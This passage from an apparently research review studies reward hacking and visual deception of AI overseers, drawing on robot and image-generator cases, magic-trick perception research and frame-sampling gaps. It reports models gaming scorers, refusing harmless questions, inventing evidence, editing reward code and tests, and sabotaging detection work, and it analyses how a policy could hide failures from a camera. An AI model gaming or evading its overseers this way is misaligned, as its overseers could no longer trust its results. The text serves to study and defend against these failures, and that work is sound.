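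Huang and colleagues therefore compared the two errors. They built a scorer with access to the game's internal state and made two flawed versions of it. One left out a percentage of the true rewards for subtasks. The other added one-off rewards, a tenth the size of a true one, to the same percentage of irrelevant positions. Agents trained with the false positives scored lower. The comparison somewhat favors the hypothesis, because a game usually has far more irrelevant positions than subtasks, so the same percentage would produce more false rewards than missing ones. However, the agents pursued the false rewards even though they were much smaller than the true ones.

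The effect was large with real vision models. Huang and colleagues used scorers built on CLIP and on a related video model in three games. In every game, agents with these rewards scored lower than agents that learned from the game's own reward alone. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the goal was to take a key and leave the room, the scorer gave rewards across much of the screen, even when the agent fell off a cliff. It also gave high scores when the researchers reversed the videos or negated the instructions.

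The agent's fall was visible, but the scorer compared images and sentences too loosely to tell it from progress, so this was not sleight of hand. The high scores for reversed videos are more relevant, because a scorer that cannot tell which event came first would be vulnerable to tricks with timing. These scoring models were older than the ones that now score robots, and they learned mostly from pictures that look unlike simple two-dimensional games.

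Together, these results help explain SOLE-R1's record. It most often erred by scoring too low, which slows a robot down or leaves it without guidance. GPT-5 most often erred by scoring too high, which rewards a policy for the wrong behavior.

### Pictures that satisfy the scorer

In a similar setup, the policy is an image generator, a rollout is one finished picture, and a vision model scores how well the picture fits the request. The generator controls every pixel, so it has far more freedom to exploit the scorer than a robot arm does.

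The best-known example is from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023). An image generator was asked for a given number of animals. LLaVA, a vision-language model, then described the picture, and the reward was how close in meaning this description was to the request. The generator learned to write the number into the picture. One example shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

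Black and colleagues identify this as a typographic attack, in which writing inside a picture changes what a model reports about it. They show examples but do not say how common the behaviour was, and they had no automatic way to catch it. For the pictures in their results, they looked through the saved versions of each generator and chose the last one before the quality began to fall.

This case clearly meets the first two conditions, because the count was wrong and the generator had no access to LLaVA or the scoring program. Of the four kinds of visual deception, it most resembles misdirection, since the turtles were in full view while something else in the picture drove the scorer's answer. Cropping out the writing and scoring the picture again would test the third condition. The reward would very likely fall, but Black and colleagues report no such test.

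The writing also meets the criterion for separating tricks from noise that happens to confuse a network, since a word should still be recognisable under different lighting or in a different colour. But a garbled caption wouldn't make a person count six turtles. The trick exploits a weakness that people don't share, and anyone who looked at a few of the pictures would notice it. This supports the idea that policies trained against models will often find tricks that look absurd to people.

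Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator called Janus-Pro separately on three kinds of score. The first predicts which pictures people prefer, the second uses an object detector to check that the requested things are present, and the third comes from a multimodal model that judges whether the picture matches the request. They also trained it on the first two combined. Every version produced distorted pictures that scored highly, with flaws such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

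To test whether the scores reflected such distortions, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one distorted picture for the same request. The human-preference score was higher for the clean picture in 108 pairs and for the distorted one in 94, barely better than chance. The object detector scored both pictures the same in 143 pairs, and the multimodal judge did so in 149. Two other scorers, which rate beauty and quality, scored the distorted picture higher more often than the clean one.

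The evidence is mixed on whether training taught the generator to distort. On a separate benchmark, the smaller version of Janus-Pro had a realism score of 0.36 before training and between 0.41 and 0.48 afterwards, depending on the reward. Many of the distortions were thus probably there from the start and training failed to remove them, as the formula of Korbak and colleagues would predict for a flaw that has no effect on the score. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* covers a larger version of the generator. Its realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 with the human-preference score and to 0.52 with the object detector, but rose to 0.58 with the multimodal judge and to 0.57 with the preference and detector scores together. Training the larger model on the preference score or the detector alone does seem to have made the distortion worse.

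None of this is sleight of hand, because the extra limb is as visible as everything else in the picture and no other view would reveal more of it. The scorers were built to measure beauty or check for objects, and anatomy had little effect on their scores. When Hong and colleagues asked another vision model specifically about unrealistic details, it picked the clean picture in 161 of the 202 pairs. As with the nut, a better question helped because it stated a criterion that had been missing.

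### False claims about what a picture shows

In another group of cases, the policy looks at a picture and its overseer checks the answer. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained vision-language models of four sizes to respond to questions about images. The models were supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. A much larger model then judged whether each response was reward hacking.

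Yao and colleagues describe three kinds:

- In *decision hacking*, the model refuses harmless questions because the reward favors refusals.
- In *evidence hacking*, it mentions things in the image to collect a bonus for visual evidence, without having based its answer on them.
- In *reward-form hacking*, it falls back on a fixed phrase that scores well whatever the question is.

The rate of hacking depended on the reward and the size of the model. The table gives the share of responses the judge classified as hacking, for questions that were clearly harmless or clearly risky. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

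| What the reward checked | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the response, with a bias towards refusal | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Also keywords from a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Also keywords for visual evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Ambiguous questions made the problem worse, and the highest hacking rate was 48.1%, for the smallest model with the crudest reward. Larger models hacked less, but with the crudest reward, the judge still rated 54.9% of the largest model's responses as worse than those the same model gave before reinforcement learning.

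To check whether training had caused the hacking, Yao and colleagues looked only at responses that earned more reward than the earlier model's response to the same question. In several set-ups, hacking was more common among these responses than overall, so training was creating new failures as well as preserving old ones.

The last row of the table is the most useful for designing a visual overseer. The third reward contained more information about the image than the second, yet hacking rose at every model size. A keyword check can confirm that a response mentions a knife, but not that the model used the knife in the picture to reach its answer. The extra check therefore offered another way to earn points. On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keywords with a vision-language model that judged whether the evidence was real, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.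 The tasks also differed, so the two results are not a clean comparison. The judge belonged to the same family of models as the policies and might share some of their mistakes.

These policies made false or empty claims about pictures, but they did not deceive anyone visually. They left the images unchanged, and the overseer's mistake was about the text. If the task is to give the right answer, one of the chart examples doesn't meet the first condition, because the model answered correctly and invented the evidence. The equivalent for a robot would be a written report that misdescribes what the camera recorded, which is a different problem from a misleading scene.

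### Altering the evaluation itself

Reward tampering fails the second condition. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguished two forms of it in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent can change the reward function, for example by rewriting the scoring program, or corrupt the information the function receives, as when a robot turns the camera to face a wall.

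The second form is close to sleight of hand, and some classifications do not separate the two. The survey by Wang and colleagues puts reward tampering, rewritten tests and "camera-angle hacks" in one class because in each the policy alters the medium through which oversight works. That grouping suits a general theory of reward hacking, but it is less helpful to an engineer, who needs different remedies for a rewritten test and a blocked view.

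The documented cases of tampering come mainly from language models that write code. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering the user to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward. It edited that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those 45 it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model without this training made no such edit in 100,000 attempts. The rate was low and the researchers had designed the tasks to encourage gaming, so the experiment shows that the behaviour can generalise but not that it is common.

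A 2025 study from Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used more realistic conditions. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training. One cheat made the program exit early so that the test system recorded a pass. Another altered the software that reported the test results. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave on unrelated tasks. When asked to help write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

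A policy that only moves a robot arm has no files to edit, so these results do not apply to it directly. They matter more for robots controlled by a large model that can also run commands on a computer.

### Few tests of viewpoint

The next table sorts the cases by the three conditions.

| Case | Task failed | Untouched overseer scored it highly | Reward disappears with a changed view, timing or question | Sleight of hand? |
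|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots scored by GPT-5 or Gemini (Schroeder and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Probably in part |
| Nut assembly (Gumbsch and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Probably, with a stricter definition of success | No, loose standard |
| Falls in *Montezuma's Revenge* (Huang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Not tested | No, poor judgement |
| Written numbers (Black and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Not tested, but likely | Yes, against a model |
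| Distorted pictures (Hong and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Often, with a question about realism | No, missing standard |
| Refusals and invented evidence (Yao and colleagues) | Usually | Yes | Depends on the checker | No, false text |
| Edited tests and reward code | Yes | No | Does not apply | No, tampering |

The record is weak in the fourth column because few controlled experiments have checked whether a learned behaviour depends on the overseer's viewpoint, even though that dependence distinguishes a hidden failure from a badly judged one. Luo and colleagues came close with their drawer experiment, in which they changed the scene in the picture and measured the effect on training. The 2017 gripper that seemed to be holding its object is the standard example of a trick that depends on the camera, but it is usually presented as an anecdote.

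A first test on simulated robots would need no new training, because a simulator can replay a saved rollout and render it from another angle. Researchers could take the rollouts that GPT-5 overrated, have it score them again from a second camera, and compare the scores. If a score dropped sharply, the policy had probably been relying on the first camera's blind spot. If it stayed high with the failure in plain view, GPT-5 had misjudged visible evidence. Researchers would also have to rescore real successes from the second camera, because an unfamiliar angle might lower every score.

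The record is also biased towards tricks that people can spot, so it would miss the best ones. Black and colleagues noticed the written numbers because the pictures looked wrong to them, and the people who reviewed robot rollouts by hand had to recognise from video what had gone wrong. A trick that fooled people equally well would pass both checks. It would be found only if someone measured the true outcome independently, as Schroeder and colleagues did, and even then the reviewer might not be able to tell from the video how the robot had done it.

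## Hiding a failure from the camera

In 2017, a simulated gripper fooled its human raters by moving into the camera's line of sight to an object, which looked like a grasp from that angle although the gripper held nothing. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced joint work with DeepMind's safety team, describes the case in two sentences and an animation, and doesn't report how often the trick occurred. But the training method is well documented, so we can work out why such a trick would be rewarded.

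### One view gives no depth

A single camera records the direction light comes from, but not how far it has travelled. An object's width in the picture is proportional to its real width divided by its distance from the lens. Suppose an object stands 100 cm from the camera, and a gripper 8 cm wide closes 80 cm from the camera on the same line of sight. In the picture, the fingers overlap the object. The main sign of the 20 cm gap is that the gripper looks a quarter wider than it would at the object's distance. A rater who doesn't know how wide the gripper should look can't use that clue. Shadows would help in a real room, but a simple simulator may not draw them well.

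OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for raters to judge depth. The announcement mentions no change of camera. The trick therefore seems to have depended on information missing from the picture, as the third condition for sleight of hand requires. But OpenAI gives no figures from before and after it added the lines.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe how the raters' choices turned into rewards. A rater watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, usually within 3 to 5 seconds. A second network, the reward predictor, then learned to give each clip a total reward R that fitted these choices:

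probability of preferring clip 1 = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Suppose raters prefer an apparent grasp to a plain miss nine times out of ten. Ignoring the method's allowance for random answers, the best fit gives the apparent grasp log 9, or about 2.2, more reward than the miss. If raters can't tell an apparent grasp from a real one, they pick each half the time, and the two get equal rewards. The policy then gains no reward by closing the 20 cm gap. Hovering in front of an object is also easier than gripping it, so an untrained policy probably hovers more often than it grips.

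Raters could also answer that they were unable to compare two clips, and the method then discarded the pair. Most of the robot scorers described earlier lack this option. But it only helps if the rater notices that something is missing, and a rater who sees what looks like a grasp has no reason to use it.

More feedback would not have helped with the gripper either. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that people reviewed only about 0.1% of an agent's behaviour, and a predictor scored the rest. In one game of Pong, the feedback stopped too early and the agent learned to hit the ball back and forth without winning or losing a point. The predictor had overrated situations that nobody had judged, which more feedback could have corrected. With the gripper, people had judged the behaviour and got it wrong, so more judgements of the same kind would have confirmed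 the mistake.

### What people see behind a finger

Conjurers use similar geometry at close range. In palming, the magician grips a coin between the muscles of the palm while pretending to pass it to the other hand. In the French drop, the magician holds up a coin in one hand and pretends to take it with the other, whose fingers hide the coin as it drops into the first hand's palm. Both are false transfers, in which spectators believe the coin has changed hands when it hasn't. *Investigating expert performance when observing magic effects* (Garcia-Pelegrin, Wilkins and Clayton, 2022) describes showing videos of both sleights to 165 people who did not practise magic. Most of their answers named the wrong hand.

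This kind of hiding needs little showmanship. *Visual Cognition and the Science of Magic* (2023) found in experiments that the magician's gaze, eye-catching motion and tension in the hand did not contribute to the French drop. This matters for robots because a policy would have more to learn if it had to direct attention as well as block the view.

Part of the explanation is amodal completion, in which people see a partly covered object as whole. Two short sticks protruding from opposite sides of a post look like one long stick, even to someone who knows there are two.

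Ekroll, De Bruyckere and colleagues (2018), in *Never Repeat the Same Trick Twice*, tested how well such tricks survive repetition. They showed 40 people videos of eight tricks, three times each, and asked after every viewing how the trick worked. Four of the tricks relied on amodal completion, such as one in which a cut rope seems whole again. The other four relied mainly on drawing attention elsewhere while the magician did something in plain view, such as dropping a cigarette into the lap. After three viewings, at most 19% of people had solved any given completion trick, while at least 42% had solved each of the others.

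The attention tricks were easier from the start, so Ekroll and colleagues also compared two tricks of each kind that only 5% to 10% of people had solved at first. Repetition still helped much more with the attention tricks. The magician knew the hypothesis and may have performed some tricks better than others, but that would not easily explain the difference in how much repetition helped.

This suggests that replaying the same video of a robot's rollout is a poor defence against hiding. A second viewing gives people another chance to notice something visible, but it adds no information about what is covered.

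The space behind an object can also look empty. Svalebjørg, Øhrn and Ekroll (2020), in *The Illusion of Absence in Magic Tricks*, ran a similar experiment online with 75 people and nine tricks. In three of the tricks, the magician's hand or finger covered the secret. In one, a large coin seemed to come out of a purse too small to hold it, but the magician had palmed it all along. These three tricks were about as hard to solve as those based on amodal completion, and much harder than those based on attention and reasoning.

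Svalebjørg and colleagues suggest that the visual system may avoid interpretations that hold only from one exact viewpoint. If a cigarette lay exactly behind a finger, a slight movement of the head would reveal it, so people see the space as empty. By the same principle, a gripper that overlaps an object in the image should look as if it is touching the object, rather than lined up with it from 20 cm away. This assumption is usually right because exact alignments are rare in everyday life, but it can fail in training, where the camera stays still and the algorithm reinforces any alignment that scores well.

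The illusion can occur without a performer. *The illusion of absence*, a paper on road accidents, applies it to cyclists who seem to appear from nowhere when they leave a driver's blind zone. In *A Perceptual Illusion of Empty Space* (Øhrn, Svalebjørg and colleagues, 2019), the apparent emptiness behind a covering object could even make something look as if it was floating. GPT-5 and Gemini made a similar mistake when they mistook a blocked view for a lifted object, although the cause may be quite different.

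The effect may be weaker on a screen. *Amodal Volume Completion and the Thin Building Illusion* reports, from informal observation, that the impression of empty space behind a pillar was much weaker or absent in photographs. However, both experiments on repeated viewing used video, and most people still failed to solve the tricks that relied on hiding.

People sometimes see objects that were never there. Tompkins, Woods and Aimola Davies (2016), in *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick*, showed 420 people four silent videos in which a magician handled a small object such as a coin or a ball. In a fifth video, the magician only mimed taking something out of a cup and making it vanish, but 32% of the viewers reported seeing an object. The earlier videos had led them to expect one. A rater who has just watched fifty successful grasps may similarly see an object in the gripper when it closes on nothing.

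The impression of a hidden object may also fade with time. In *The curious influence of timing on the magical experience*, Beth and Ekroll (2015) varied how long a magician waited after a false transfer before opening the empty hand. According to Tompkins and colleagues, the magician in the videos pretended to pass a poker chip from one hand to the other. When the delay grew from 1 to 32 seconds, the trick's magical effect weakened by 38% on average. A longer wait gives viewers no obvious reason to change their minds about where the chip is, so Beth and Ekroll discuss whether the visual impression of the chip decays.

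This finding probably matters less for robots because it concerns how magical a trick feels, while an overseer only has to believe that the task is done. A conjurer also has to open the empty hand at some point for the trick to work, whereas a rollout can end with the drawer shut.

### Observers with other expectations

A visual reward model has neither hands nor a human visual system, so tricks that fool people might not fool it. Experiments with animals show that some sleights depend on expectations that not all observers have.

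Garcia-Pelegrin, Schnell and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the perceptual inabilities of Eurasian jays*, performed three sleights for six jays, birds of the crow family that had learned to peck at the fist holding a worm. Two of the sleights, palming and the French drop, were false transfers, in which the object only appears to change hands. In the third, a fast pass, the object does change hands, but too quickly for the observer to see. The fast pass misled the jays, but the false transfers did not. The Conversation's *We performed magic tricks on birds* reports that all three sleights fooled a group of 80 people.

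The jays had not recognized the false transfers as tricks. ScienceAlert describes control trials with slower movements, which suggested that the birds assumed a worm stayed where it was unless they saw it move.

Garcia-Pelegrin, Miller and colleagues later tested whether such expectations depend on the observer's own hands (*Manual action expectation and biomechanical ability in three species*, 2023). They performed the French drop with food for eight capuchins, eight squirrel monkeys and eight marmosets. Capuchins can press the thumb against a fingertip as people do. Squirrel monkeys can press it against the side of a finger, but a marmoset's thumb lines up with its fingers and can't press against them.

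According to the University of Cambridge's *Sleight of hand magic trick only fools monkeys with opposable thumbs*, the French drop fooled capuchins 81% of the time, squirrel monkeys 93% and marmosets 6%. The marmosets' 6% was one mistake in 16 choices, two per monkey. When the magician then pretended to take the food with the whole hand, a grip that marmosets also use, all three species mostly chose the wrong hand.

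The researchers conclude that an animal's own hands strongly influence what it expects of other hands. The squirrel monkeys complicate this a little, because they can't perform the full grip and the researchers had expected the trick not to fool them. Exposure to human hands doesn't seem to be enough to create these expectations. The marmosets, which people regularly fed by hand, probably had more experience of human hands than the other two species. *Development of cognition in corvids* makes the same point about jays.

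The French drop also has a matching real transfer, in which the second hand covers the coin in the same way but actually takes it. The coin doesn't come back into view in either version. In their 2022 experiment, Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues showed both versions to 93 magicians and to the non-magicians. The monkeys also saw both.

| Observer | French drop | Matching real transfer |
|---|---|---|
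| People who don't practise magic | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |
| Magicians with at least five years' practice | Mostly right | About chance |
| Capuchins | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |
| Squirrel monkeys | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |
| Marmosets | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |

The marmosets' errors on the real transfer could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but no group did well on both versions. An observer who can't see the coin has to rely on assumptions, and those that worked for the trick worked badly for the real transfer. The experienced magicians resemble a reward model that has learned to be suspicious, though they mostly chose correctly on a different real transfer, in which the coin was visible as it dropped from one hand to the other. SOLE-R1 made a similar trade by tending to give low scores when a view was unclear.

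### A tracking network as spectator

A vision model can learn human expectations from human labels, so it may not resist the French drop as marmosets do, even though it has no thumbs. *Playing magic tricks to deep neural networks untangles human deception* (Zaghi-Lara, Gea and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using DeepLabCut, a program that learns to track chosen points through a video after a person has marked them in some of the frames.

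A professional magician performed short coin tricks without speech or props. For each video, a person marked the coins in roughly 5% of the frames. When a coin was out of sight, she clicked where she thought it was, for example in the closed left fist. The network learned from these marks and then marked the rest of the same video.

| Trick | What the camera recorded | Expected to fool people | Fooled the network |
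|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Throwing | Coin mostly out of sight | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Dropping | Coin mostly out of sight | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Dragging | Coins visible some of the time | Yes | No |
| 4. Placing | Coin visible at the crucial moment | Yes | No |
| 5. Grasping | Coins visible as the hands take them | Yes | No |
| 6. Throwing, done badly on purpose | Coin briefly visible, edge-on | No | Yes |
| 7. Grasping, done slowly on purpose | Coins easy to see | No | No |

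On the first two tricks, the person who labeled the frames had marked the coin in the wrong fist, and the network reproduced her guess. This shows that a network can learn a human error from its labels, but not that it would make the same error without them. The reward predictor in the 2017 gripper case would have learned the raters' mistake in the same way. Reward models trained on human scores could too, if the scorers see only what the camera shows.

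In tricks 3 to 5, the coins were visible and the network tracked them. It processes every whole frame, so speed and misdirected attention make no difference. In trick 6, however, the coin flew across edge-on and looked like a rod. The network had learned to detect discs, so it kept marking the fist. A robot could produce a similar error by accident if it turned an object to an angle that was rare in the scorer's training data, and a person watching the video would probably notice.

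The evidence has other limits. Zaghi-Lara and colleagues did not test an audience, and they used the positions of the network's marks to judge whether it was fooled. When a fist took an unfamiliar shape, the marks sometimes landed on the magician's eyes or jacket buttons. The network also gives the same marks when the video runs backwards, whereas a modern video model can in principle use the order of events, including which hand held the coin last.

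Newer models can also try to explain a trick in words. *MMR-V* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,257 multiple-choice questions about 317 videos, including some questions about how a magic trick works. One answer depends on noticing two lighters in the magician's hand, which only a few frames show. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 64.3% of all the questions correctly, while people averaged 86% on a sample of 200. Models did particularly badly on three of the ten categories, including the one with the magic questions. They often studied the frame the question mentioned and then reasoned from the text, without looking for evidence elsewhere in the video.

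The overall score does not measure skill with magic tricks, and current models are much stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the wrong options also came from GPT-4o's mistakes, which may have made the test harder for models than for people. The lighters are still a useful example of a secret that is hidden for most of a video but visible in some frames. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 42.6% with 16 frames to 48.0% with 512. Robometer receives only eight frames, which might not include any that reveal the secret.

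### Moving the camera

These results come from people, animals and older models, so the prediction they suggest is an inference. Hiding should be the easiest of the four kinds of visual deception for training to find, because a clumsy policy can block the view by accident. People and vision models should also be most alike in their vulnerability to it. If the video contains nothing that separates success from failure, a stronger model has no more evidence than a weak one.

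Overseers should differ mainly in what they assume about the part they can't see. When the view is blocked, people will often see a completed grasp. A scorer that tends to hallucinate success, as GPT-5 did, should be as easy to fool as people are. A cautious scorer, like SOLE-R1, should be harder to fool with a hidden failure, but it should also underrate real successes that end out of sight, such as a cup in a closed drawer. Since a perfectly hidden failure can at best score the same as a success, hiding should be most common on tasks where the untrained policy blocks the view more often than it succeeds.

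A second camera could test this if it plays no part in the reward. Scoring from both cameras would be a defence, and the policy could adapt to it. Engineers would train a policy on scores from camera A and record every rollout with camera B, which must be well to the side. If B's line of sight to the object is at an angle θ to A's, the 20 cm gap appears to B as a sideways distance of about 20 × sin θ cm. That is less than 2 cm at 5°, 10 cm at 30° and the full 20 cm at 90°.

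The simulator's ground truth would identify the failures that scored as successes from camera A. If the policy is hiding failures from that camera, these cases should become more common during training, and they should lose their high scores when the same scorer is given camera B's video. Real successes should keep their high scores, as in the replay test suggested earlier for GPT-5's rollouts.

A stricter version would train another policy from the same starting point, using only the scores from camera B. The first policy's gripper should then tend to stop between camera A and the object, and the second policy's between camera B and the object. If both policies fail in the same way wherever the camera is, the prediction is wrong. Human raters could replace the scorer in the same experiment, with and without white lines in the scene.

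## Acting while the observer misses the change

A robot that drops a cup at a moment the observer misses doesn't need to hide the cup behind its gripper. People often miss large changes when something briefly interrupts their view, which psychologists call change blindness. Many reward models receive only a handful of frames from each rollout, so their view is constantly interrupted.

### Large changes that people miss

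In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) alternated a photograph with a copy in which one thing was a different colour, in a different place, or missing. Each image stayed on the screen for 240 milliseconds, followed by a grey blank for 80 milliseconds. Each version appeared twice in a row, so the picture changed every 640 milliseconds. Ten people searched 48 such scenes for up to a minute each, knowing that something would change.

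Viewers took 4.7 seconds on average to find a change to a central object, one that at least three of five other people had mentioned when describing the scene. They took 10.9 seconds to find changes to objects that nobody had mentioned, and more than 50 seconds in some pictures, even though these changes covered a larger area on average. Without the blank screens between images, viewers found the changes in 0.9 seconds.

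A change normally produces a motion signal that draws attention to its location. A blank between versions of the picture makes the whole picture flash, which masks that signal, so people have to search object by object. Two more experiments ruled out simpler explanations. Showing each version for 560 milliseconds without a break barely helped, so people had not lacked time to take the picture in. Naming the changing part in advance helped a lot, so the blanks had not made that part hard to see.

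An interruption can hide a change without covering it. In *"Mud Splashes" Render Picture Changes Invisible*, O'Regan, Rensink and Clark (1996) changed a prominent object in a picture every 6.2 seconds and at the same moment spattered six small shapes on the picture for 80 milliseconds, without covering the object. People needed several repetitions, and sometimes many more, to notice the change, but they noticed it immediately when the shapes were absent. In a later note, *Change-blindness as a result of 'mudsplashes'*, O'Regan, Rensink and Clark (1999) warn that drivers and people watching surveillance screens could miss dangerous events in full view for the same reason. A robot arm might create a similar distraction by knocking over a block just as the cup slips.

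Change blindness also occurs face to face. *Current Approaches to Change Blindness* (Simons, 2000) describes an experiment by Simons and Daniel Levin in which an experimenter asked a pedestrian for directions. Two people then carried a door between the experimenter and the pedestrian, and behind it a different experimenter took over the conversation. Only half of the pedestrians noticed the switch, although the two experimenters differed in height, build, clothing, haircut and voice. In short films, nearly two-thirds of viewers did not notice when a different person replaced the central actor. The pedestrians and viewers were attending to the person who changed, but they had no reason to look for a change.

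Someone who rates robot videos is better able to notice a change than the pedestrians were. The instruction names the cup, which makes it a central object, and the rater knows that robots fail. The slowest searches in the flicker experiment probably exaggerate how easily a rater would lose track of the cup. But the rater doesn't know what kind of failure to look for, and may stop looking after many successful attempts.

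### Stored, overwritten or never compared

Psychologists disagree about what happens to the first picture in the observer's mind. Rensink and colleagues argue that the next view overwrites anything the observer was not attending to, leaving nothing to compare. Their argument relies on the blank between the pictures lasting only 80 milliseconds, while a detailed visual trace lasts about 300. If the trace also survived the arrival of the next picture, people could find a moved object by looking for a double image, with the old position beside the new one.

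Another account is that people store too little of the first picture. *Detecting multiple simultaneous and sequential feature changes* contrasts this with the view that the first memory is fuller but fragile. People may also store both versions and never compare them. Simons points out that missing a change doesn't prove that the memory of the original is gone, since people could still have it but lack conscious access to it. *Event-related potentials reveal rapid registration of features of infrequent changes*, a study of brain responses during change blindness, supports the idea that unnoticed changes leave some trace. This counts against the claim that people store nothing outside the focus of attention, but it leaves open how much detail they keep.

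The remedy for a human rater depends on which account is right. If people remember both versions of the scene but don't compare them, telling the rater to compare the cup's position before and after should help. If they no longer remember the first version, the rater needs to see both pictures side by side.

Uninterrupted video should help whichever of these explanations is right, because it preserves the motion signal that draws attention to a change. That signal is less dependable when the change is slow. *Attentive and Pre-Attentive Processes in Change Detection and Identification* notes that changes often "pop out" when one image directly follows another, but that people can miss a change that happens very slowly. A rater might therefore miss a cup that creeps off the edge of a tray, even if they would notice one that drops. A rater who gets eight still pictures instead of the video is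 in a similar position to a participant in the flicker experiment.

### What falls between two frames

Suppose a reward model takes eight evenly spaced frames from a 12-second rollout, including the first and the last. The seven gaps between them are each 12 ÷ 7, or about 1.7 seconds. If a cup slips out of the gripper and out of sight in 0.4 seconds, no frame records the slip as long as it starts in the first 1.3 seconds of a gap. For an event at a random moment, ignoring small effects at the two ends of the rollout,

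chance that no frame records it = 1 − (length of event ÷ length of gap) = 1 − 0.4 ÷ 1.71 ≈ 77%.

The formula holds for events shorter than the gap. Longer events always appear in at least one frame.

| Frames | Rollout | Gap | Chance of missing a 0.4-second event | Chance of missing a 1-second event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 seconds | 4.29 seconds | 91% | 77% |
| 8 | 12 seconds | 1.71 seconds | 77% | 42% |
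| 13 (one per second) | 12 seconds | 1 second | 60% | 0% |
| 16 | 12 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 50% | 0% |
| 31 | 12 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 0% | 0% |

This differs from change blindness. The flicker experiment showed people both versions of the picture repeatedly, and they could find the change by searching, but a reward model can't find a slip that was missing from its input.

A gap between frames hides an event but not its result. If the cup lands on the floor in front of the camera, the last frame will show it there. A trick that relies on timing therefore also needs an ending that looks like success, such as a closed drawer with the cup hidden behind it.

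The gaps also matter less if the reward model runs throughout the rollout. Robometer's eight frames always include the current one, so if it ran at every step, each moment would appear once as the current frame. The score might then dip during the slip and recover a second later. Whether the dip reduces the policy's reward depends on whether the engineer rewards the whole attempt or only the final score. The calculation applies most directly to a reward model that scores each rollout once, at the end.

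### Changes that models do receive

More frames won't help much if a model misreads the ones it already gets. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced VSTAT, a set of 1,500 questions about 834 videos, such as how many pages someone turns in a book. No single frame contains the answer to any of them. People answered 90.5% correctly, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 44%.

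To test whether frame sampling caused the errors, the researchers took five-second simulated videos and repeated every frame five times. Gemini samples one frame per second, and each event in the original videos lasted at least 0.2 seconds. In the stretched videos, each event therefore lasted at least one second, long enough for Gemini to sample it. Accuracy rose only from 51.4% to 53.6%. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 39.2%.

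Gemini's main difficulty was recognising the events. When Yu and colleagues replaced the video with a written account of each step on three simple tasks, the leading models answered perfectly. The researchers also compared Gemini's written reasoning with the videos and attributed more than half of its failures to misidentified events. Coding agents that could write their own video-analysis programs also scored close to chance, though they were tested on only 39 questions.

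These questions are harder than most judgements about a robot, because misreading one event in a long chain can make the answer wrong. A reward model may only have to detect that the gripper is empty. So the stretching experiment shows that extra frames are not enough for tracking a long series of events, but gaps between frames could still matter when a single slip decides the outcome.

Models also have trouble with the simplest version of the task, comparing two pictures. *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 3,900 pairs of web-page screenshots that differed in one visual property, such as font weight or line spacing. The best model identified 40.7% of the changes. On the hardest third, where the changes were smallest, no model reached 23%.

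Larger changes to any one property were easier to find, but when different properties were compared, the number of changed pixels did not predict which changes the models found. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 87% of the changes that moved whole rows of text, but no model detected more than 27% of changes to a colour gradient. Similarly, people in the flicker experiment took longer to find changes that were larger but less central.

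The test also included 500 identical pairs to measure how often models reported a difference that wasn't there. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did so in only 0.4% of these pairs, but they identified only about 31% of the real changes. A reward model with the same tendency to report no change would often treat a cup that had left the gripper as still there. The comparison is loose because a missing cup is a much more obvious change than a slightly rounder button.

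Some things are visible to people only because they move. For *Time Blindness*, Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) made 451 videos of black-and-white noise. In most of them, the noise inside the outline of a word or object drifted one way while the noise outside drifted the other way, so people could see the shape only while the video played. They recognised 98% of the shapes. Every model tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, scored 0%.

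Widely spaced frames make a drifting pattern harder to follow, so sampling could account for part of this result. Newer models may also do better. Most objects in a robot video are visible in every frame, so the 0% is weak evidence of how often a reward model would misjudge an ordinary rollout. It is more relevant to whether uninterrupted video would help, because a model that makes little use of motion would benefit less than a person would.

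More frames do help with some questions. In *ActionLens*, Faure, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models how a marked person's action changed during a film clip, for example from standing to bending. The wrong options included the same two actions in reverse order. InternVL3.5-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, answered 40.2% of these questions correctly with one frame and 63.4% with eight, while people scored 84.5%. Averaged over all five question types, the three models in this experiment gained little beyond 8 to 16 frames.

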